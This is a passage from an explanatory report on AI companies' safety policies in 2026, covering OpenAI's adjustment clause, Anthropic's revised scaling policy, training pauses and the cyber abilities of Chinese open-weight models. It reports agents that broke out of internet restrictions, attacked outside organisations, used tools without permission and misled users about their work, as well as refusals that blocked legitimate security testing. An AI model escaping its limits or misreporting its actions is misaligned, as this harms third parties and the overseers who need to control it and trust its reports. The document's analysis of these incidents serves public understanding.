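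If the accord does help to prevent a law, companies that didn't sign, such as DeepSeek and Mistral AI, would also escape a new American requirement, without having promised anything. But the administration preferred light regulation before the signing, so it's hard to credit the signatories with preventing a law.

AI Central makes almost the opposite complaint. It argues that if Congress eventually adopts the four layers, the six companies will have written rules they already follow, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors will have to pay for new teams, audits and board committees. If so, the signatories would be undercutting smaller rivals by raising their costs. A start-up with a five-person board would find it harder to set up an independent safety committee than Google would. The argument is weaker if a law exempts small developers, and it doesn't show that the controls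 are unnecessary.

The News International notes that the internal controls and outside audits the six companies proposed in the accord were already in draft state and federal legislation.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary from 26 October, describes what happened in the following weeks. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson and two other officials. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline at the start of February 2027. California enacted a process for approving AI auditors, which could supply the common standard that the accord lacks. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation much like the accord's.

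Crowell & Moring says it is unclear whether the many companies that deploy other developers' models will adopt the accord. The firm also warns that the signatories' regular meetings could create problems under competition law. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development, so the six companies may have to be careful even about setting shared standards.

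## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies to allow for less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added an adjustment clause to its safety framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and stopped promising to meet them alone. Both companies still paused some training for safety reasons that summer, and in September OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to launch in October.

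### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make a known way of causing severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model could create a new way with no real precedent. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

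The clause applies if another developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a model would increase the danger to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This reasoning concerns shared danger, and the clause does not mention lost customers.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It may then adjust its safeguards in the same capability area, so a rival's careless biology model wouldn't justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. It must also meet these conditions:

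- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The public announcement gives outsiders a chance to dispute the decision. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it seems, because if the rival has published its weights and users have stripped out the refusals, even a crude filter would be more protective. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether weaker safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own safety leaders, makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

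Two companies that both make this promise can't keep cutting their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. A third developer that hasn't made the promise could still lead both to weaken theirs.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the clause, mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous model, not one that develops it without releasing it. In practice, the clause may apply mostly to releases, because OpenAI can download and test an open-weight model but would struggle to confirm what a competitor was keeping on its own servers.

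OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It promised to say so if it did, and its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra, its most dangerous model at the time, describe extra safeguards.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The clause's three conditions don't apply to that decision, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required without announcing an adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a reader might learn that a rival's model had affected the decision.

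Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause soon after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, described the new version as clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it argued that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

In OpenAI's defence, any company can weaken a voluntary framework by rewriting it, and a clause with published conditions at least lets outsiders know what to expect. The clause may also offer some legal protection in California, where a developer that lowers its safeguards under conditions it has already published can argue that it hasn't violated its framework. OpenAI adopted the clause before California passed its law on frameworks, so this probably wasn't its original purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI published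 a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Other companies have made their safeguards depend on rivals in less explicit ways. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, tied Meta's obligations to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A rival's release can therefore reduce those obligations without Meta deciding to change them, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible.

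### Anthropic's old promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic was supposed to have the matching safeguards in place before launching it, and in some cases before training it further. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail and activated it in May 2025, and ASL-3 is still its level of protection against chemical and biological misuse. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because models that dangerous were still several generations away.

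As those models came closer, the blank levels became a problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, says people generally took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The old policy seemed to require that pause even if every competitor carried on.

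But Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. METR, which worked with him on the idea in 2023, suggested such an exception from the beginning. A developer could continue if it believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

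Anyone who thought Anthropic had promised to stop no matter what others did had misread the policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misreading.

### What version 3 changed

The third version of Anthropic's policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to pursue whatever other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to manage the risks of advanced AI adequately. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out all of the second set alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

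Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to develop a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that works better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

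Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how someone might misuse them and which safeguards are active. The reports must address any gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced version 3 of the policy, none of its models required such a review, but the company said it was already running trials.

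Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. One is that dangerous capabilities were hard to recognise. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because better models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but results like these weren't persuasive enough.

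The other reasons are that American politics had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic says it could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

Anthropic says little about rivals in its announcement. In the policy, it warns that the least careful developers could set the pace, but it doesn't claim that any rival had already undercut it. This fits the account of Karnofsky, who began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and describes it mainly as a correction of design mistakes. He thinks the lack of regulation was already well known and did not prompt the change.

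Version 3 of Anthropic's policy weakened a promise about future models more than existing protections. Anthropic kept its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, although it could have saved money and annoyed fewer customers by dropping them. A company losing business to competitors without such filters would probably have dropped them first.

### Objections to the new policy

Karnofsky defends the change partly by pointing to the pressure that the earlier policy put on Anthropic's staff. If the company had decided that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have called for a ruinous pause. Staff were therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't passed the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

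This is a good argument against letting a company judge a test that could shut it down, but the company could let outsiders judge the test instead of removing the penalty. Version 3 requires outside review only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky says the requirement would ideally start sooner, but that Anthropic has little experience with such reviews, and that independent reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic staff have friends in AI safety organisations or may become major donors to them.

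One worry about the change is that Anthropic has shown other companies how to drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that abandoning the promise at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready, would have set a worse example. He doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so he sees little value in pretending otherwise.

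Anthropic could also have kept the old requirements and published the new Risk Reports alongside them. Karnofsky says staff would then have had two conflicting plans, one to pursue ambitious but achievable goals and the other to pursue whatever would make the risk very low, even if nobody knew how. He also thinks Risk Reports would be less honest if a frank conclusion could force the company to stop.

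Anthropic's new policy doesn't require the reports to be good, so a company that copied it could publish perfunctory ones. Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare companies' reports, and that Anthropic can pressure others by writing good ones. Such pressure might work on a closely watched company, like the firm with a high chance of discovery in the race game, but much less well on a little-known developer.

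Politicians could also conclude that companies' promises are worthless. Karnofsky thinks the message is accurate, because Anthropic is admitting that it can't keep the risks low without regulation. One critic was less upset by the weaker promises than by what looked like an attempt to avoid responsibility for getting such regulation passed. The policy partly addresses this criticism. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, the policy requires its Risk Report to describe what it did to warn the public and encourage governments to act, and how its precautions compare with those of its main competitors.

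### Which rivals the companies had in mind

Neither policy seems aimed mainly at small developers. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", which would exclude a start-up whose models are well behind the best. Karnofsky has written that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He didn't name them, and they could include a large American company or a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

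The length of a pause affects which rivals could overtake the developer that pauses. Mozilla's September estimate put open-weight models just over four months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. A two-week pause by Anthropic would use up about an eighth of that lead, so an open-weight developer would still be behind, but a closed competitor with an equally good model could overtake it. If Anthropic stopped for a year to improve its security, several open-weight developers might overtake it too. The pause could slow any that rely on distillation, because they would have no new Anthropic models to learn from, though they could still distill other companies' models.

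The years-long pause that Karnofsky feared would therefore have exposed Anthropic to both kinds of rival. For the shorter delays that companies have accepted, large closed competitors are the more likely concern.

A rival's model can make safeguards against misuse less useful even if it isn't the best available, as long as it is good enough for someone who wants to cause harm. An open-weight model with High capability could easily meet the terms of OpenAI's clause, since nobody can monitor its users. Its developer might be much smaller than OpenAI and still count as a frontier developer because of that one model. Open-weight developers are therefore more likely to give OpenAI grounds for weakening a filter than for rushing a launch.

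### How small increases add up

Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense for a single decision, because withholding something people can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But each release adds to what is already available when the next company decides, so the baseline for measuring marginal risk keeps changing.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% a year. Suppose also that every developer promises not to release a model that would increase the current risk by more than a tenth, and that each release increases it by exactly a tenth.

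| Number of releases | Yearly risk | Increase from the latest release | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.11 points | 0.21 points |
| 4 | 1.46% | 0.13 points | 0.46 points |
| 8 | 2.14% | 0.19 points | 1.14 points |

After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled even though every developer has kept its promise. If they had agreed to cap the total risk at 2%, the eighth release would have broken the rule. The risk ratchets up because each company accepts the earlier increases and nobody is responsible for reversing them.

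Companies can also use each other's carelessness as an excuse for their own. Suppose 100 people ask Alder's model for help with an attack. Alder's filter would block 90 of them, but 80 of those could get the same help from its rival, Birch. Alder can then argue that its filter keeps only ten people from getting help, which hardly justifies the trouble it causes honest customers. If Alder drops the filter, Birch can make the same argument against adding one. Both would be right about the effect of acting alone, even though filters on both models might stop most of the 90.

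OpenAI's clause would stop it from going that far, because OpenAI has to remain more protective than the rival. But the ban on meaningfully increasing "the overall risk" sets no date from which to measure the increase. If OpenAI measures from the day after a rival's careless release, the baseline already includes the risk from that release.

The risk won't necessarily grow as steadily as in the table. If several models can already teach someone to do a dangerous thing, another model of the same ability adds almost no risk. The baseline risk can also fall. In November 2026, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown and highly severe flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A model that could have exploited those flaws becomes less dangerous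 once users install the fixes. There are fewer such remedies in biology, because nobody can send people an update that protects them from a new virus.

A fixed limit on total risk would stop the ratchet, but it would also be unfair. The developer whose release happened to cross the limit would have to hold it back, while those that had used up most of the allowance kept their customers. Companies would also need to agree on how to measure the risk, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests how hard that would be.

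### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer of 2026. If competition from careless rivals had been the main influence on them, they should have become steadily less willing to accept delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access, then resumed that work in stages as it improved security. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability.

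OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The company began a limited release of the model two days later.

OpenAI's framework probably contributed to this caution. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company had to act before Astra was ready for customers. But the Hugging Face attack would have pressured OpenAI to improve its security anyway.

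OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output, though the figure varied a lot between tasks. This is one of the few published estimates of the resources a safety measure uses. A rival without monitoring could do about a fifth more of that kind of work with the same computers. The estimate doesn't cover filters on customers' requests, so it can't be used to work out how much a rival would save by leaving those out.

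OpenAI paused training a second time in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training had found a way around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run for good, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its security further. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) noted that OpenAI's improvements after the Hugging Face attack hadn't been enough.

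Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause a suspicious run if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. In September, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. Business Standard reported that the run should have stopped automatically, and that its failure to do so left staff unsure whether to intervene.

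OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. On the same day, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

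The company also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that the launch had been only weeks away. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist through obstacles. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that in tests it sometimes went too far, for instance by trying to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's standard for staying within its permissions. OpenAI may still base later models on the underlying model.

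That decision probably cost OpenAI more than either pause, because it gave up a product it could have sold. But customers would also have had reason to avoid the product, because a business that lets an agent into its accounts needs the agent to respect its permissions and report honestly on its work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to meet this standard even if its competitors didn't.

Anthropic disclosed similar trouble in July, when it said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

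On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could arrange without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

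The essay follows the same reasoning as version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together, but he didn't offer to slow down alone before the others agreed. The accord that six companies signed later that month included outside audits but set no limit on the pace of development.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept delays even in a competitive market. They are weaker evidence of how the companies would respond to undercutting, because they mostly concerned models that broke into other people's systems on their own. If OpenAI's agent attacks a company, OpenAI gets the blame, and the attack does the same harm even if a rival's agents behave just as badly. Marginal risk is therefore no excuse for such an attack, but it is a much better excuse for removing a filter when a criminal can get the same answer from a free model.

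The pauses, two weeks in the summer and about one in September, were also too short for many competitors to catch up, and OpenAI hasn't said how long it would have been willing to wait. It kept releasing models, and on 5 November offered GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that OpenAI rated this model Critical as well and planned to give more approved customers access over the following weeks.

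Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including isolated test environments and close monitoring. If the new framework makes more of these measures compulsory, OpenAI will have to decide whether the adjustment clause should apply to them. A rival's carelessness might justify a weaker filter on customers' questions, but it would be a poor reason for OpenAI to stop monitoring its own agents.

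## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026 the developers most likely to meet the terms of OpenAI's adjustment clause were two Chinese companies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on its own service in July and published the weights soon after. Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledge but had published no safety framework by the end of 2025, and Moonshot had never signed.

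Government testers examined both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so there is fairly good evidence about how much they added to the shared danger, but weaker evidence about customers. In October, Moonshot released another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking, so the company doesn't fully fit the usual picture of a careless rival.

### What Kimi K3 could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

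One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw in an attack. The score depends on how far the model gets, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

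UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but much worse than the leading American models. The exact exploit scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited completely | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
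| Steps reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. An attacker could also keep trying, and if the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the staff and prevent a second.

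The testers switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, but customers get those models with the filters on. A criminal might get more help from an unguarded model that scores 32.2% than from a guarded one that could score 76.2% without its filters. The difference would depend on how well the filters work, which the testers didn't measure.

K3's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. K3 scored about eight points higher on exploits and got six steps further into the network on average. Modest increases like these drive the marginal-risk ratchet. Moonshot could also reasonably cite the results in favor of release, since K3 was far behind the best closed models.

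### What the models refused to do

UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" exploits or attacks during their tests. The Decoder summarised this as K3 helping "without pushback", but the original wording does not rule out occasional refusals.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

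CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. CAISI reported that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which suggests that it blocked some. The two results could both be right, because refusals depend on which questions testers choose. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so Z.ai had apparently done some safety work.

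Users who download the weights can remove the models' refusals, but Z.ai and Moonshot also sell access through their own services, where they could screen requests as Anthropic does. Releasing the weights doesn't explain why a company's own service would lack a filter.

A better excuse for leaving out cyber refusals is that they can block honest users, as when Claude turned SaferAI away. People who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Hugging Face, for instance, used open-weight models while fighting off OpenAI's agents in July. A developer could leave out cyber refusals to serve such customers, to save effort, or because it hadn't thought much about misuse, and the test results would be the same in each case.

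### A lag of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most detailed estimate of the capability lag. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, then counted the months between their releases.

On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In The Last Ones, a network attack test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in the network attack. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

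AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. CAISI independently rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, on overall ability. The lag therefore varies by skill, and an estimate for hacking is weak evidence of the lag in biology.

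The lag limits how long a closed developer can keep a dangerous ability from malicious users by restricting its own model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5, only to a few businesses in a programme called Glasswing.

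If open-weight models followed the April models by four to seven months, people could download models with similar abilities between August and November. Until then, the chosen businesses could find and fix their own security flaws before most attackers had an equally good tool. Afterwards, Anthropic could still refuse to serve an attacker, but the attacker could use an open-weight model instead. Even if Anthropic kept its restriction for years, most of the security benefit might come in the first few months.

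AISI does not claim that open-weight models will keep to this timetable. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February and earlier, and says the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's jumps. K3, which came out three months after those jumps, was still far behind.

### Prices and customers

AISI also worked out what it would cost to run each model at the developer's advertised price. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full allowance of text would cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the costs per task were:

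| Closed model | Cost | Open-weight model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These prices give customers a strong reason to switch, but missing safeguards can explain only a small part of the difference. Suppose that filters and monitoring added 20% to Anthropic's costs, the figure OpenAI gave for monitoring its own agents, and that Anthropic passed all of it on to customers. Without those safeguards, the $85 attempt would cost about $71, still far more than with GLM-5.2.

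Prices also vary widely among open-weight developers. V4-Pro cost about a fortieth as much as GLM-5.2 in the network attack, yet AISI said safeguards barely hindered its tests of either model. The Decoder described K3 as only slightly cheaper than the Western models it competed with. Differences in model size, efficiency and profit margin probably affect prices much more than the cost of a filter does.

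Some developers may also be selling at a loss. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, it charged $0.60 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.50 per million of output, while OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for a comparable model. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* suspected that the low prices were part of an attempt to flood the market with cheap products and then dominate it.

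Moonshot's prices have since risen. K3.1 Pro costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This implies that K3 cost $3 and $15, or five to six times as much as K2 a year earlier. Moonshot could raise its prices that far only if it offered customers something besides low prices.

Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August and that the company hoped to reach $2 billion by the end of 2026. These revenue figures exclude people who run the weights on their own computers without paying Moonshot, and they don't show how many customers came from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of these figures identifies customers who left a committed company because of its precautions, so they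 aren't evidence of undercutting in the strict sense.

Few people can run the largest models at home. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report, lists K3.1 Pro's weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Both versions are far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Anyone with a good gaming computer could run Stable Diffusion, but most people who want K3.1 Pro will have to use Moonshot's service or another company's.

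Those hosts could screen requests and close accounts, which might partly restore the safeguards that Moonshot can't enforce on a downloaded copy. Moonshot doesn't appear to require hosts to do this. Under the model's licence, according to Metro Libre, a business that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must reach an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Both conditions protect Moonshot's income and reputation. A criminal group with enough money could also rent the computers and run the model without a host's filters.

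### Distillation

A developer can save far more by copying a competitor's model than by leaving out a filter. In distillation, the developer sends the competitor's model many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Suppose Alder spends $500 million on research that makes its model good at accounting. Birch pays $5 million for Alder's answers to accounting questions and trains on them. If Birch's model becomes nearly as good, Birch can charge much less, because it has only $5 million to recover. Birch is free-riding on Alder's research, and this takes away some of the income that pays for Alder's safety work. Free-riding isn't undercutting by itself, since Birch would be doing it even if Alder had no safety framework.

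Americans have accused both Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't reply to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

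Neither accusation proves distillation. Outsiders usually infer it from similarities between two models' answers, but these can also come from training on the other model's answers that people have posted online. A company that suspects its model was copied has better evidence, because it can look for accounts that sent suspicious numbers of questions, but it also has a commercial interest in making the accusation.

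The Decoder offers an argument for believing the charge that Moonshot copied Claude. K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but did badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so anyone copying Claude would collect many answers about programming but very few about attacks. If Moonshot did copy Claude, the filters limited what it could learn as well as what Anthropic's own customers could do.

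The explanation fits the results, but so do others. The Decoder also noted that K3 was far behind in mathematics, which a filter on hacking questions wouldn't explain. K3 may have been weaker than its best-known scores suggested. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

If filters do hold back a developer that copies Anthropic's answers, the effect may not last long. Z.ai had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise finding flaws in controlled environments. A developer with enough computing power can teach a model to hack this way without Anthropic's answers.

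### How Z.ai and the American companies reacted

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave selected security companies access in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 scored.

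Z.ai was imitating, on a smaller scale, what Anthropic had done with Mythos. This was surprising from a company that hadn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to be good at this work, and a two-week delay gives defenders very little time compared with a lag of four to seven months. Once the weights are out, the company can't extend the delay if it proves too short.

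OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded three days later with a public warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted his warning with K3's failure to fully exploit any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, and suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat. K3 was older than the model Brockman had in mind, so its failure only partly addresses his concern. His warning also served OpenAI's interests, because restrictions on open weights would hurt its competitors most.

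OpenAI spent August tightening its controls on Astra, though it could have cited these models as a reason to lower its safeguards. GLM-5.2 had by then been public for two months, with hardly any barrier to its use for hacking. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos 5 a month after GLM-5.2 came out. Perhaps the Chinese models weren't yet good enough to make these precautions seem pointless. If so, a shorter lag would put more pressure on both companies.

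### The data Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as the company's flagship. While developing the model, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two of the later stages of training, one using a body of text and the other a set of environments in which the model practised tasks and learned from the results. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming exercises.

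Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version that hadn't had this treatment. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the untreated version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Successes fell by about a tenth and failures doubled. Someone who needs to break into one particular system might notice the difference, but a criminal who will take any victim probably wouldn't.

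K3.1 Pro also did better than K3 on this test, as The Indian Express reported. Although Moonshot had made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it could have been, the model was still more dangerous than K3.

Results on ExploitBench suggest that the increase was large. IT之家 gives K3.1 Pro a score of 74.7%, while the government testers recorded 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Moonshot's testing conditions may have differed from the governments', but if the scores are roughly comparable, people could by early November download a model about as good at writing exploits as the best closed models tested in July. Closed models had improved by then, and IT之家's table gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 91% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

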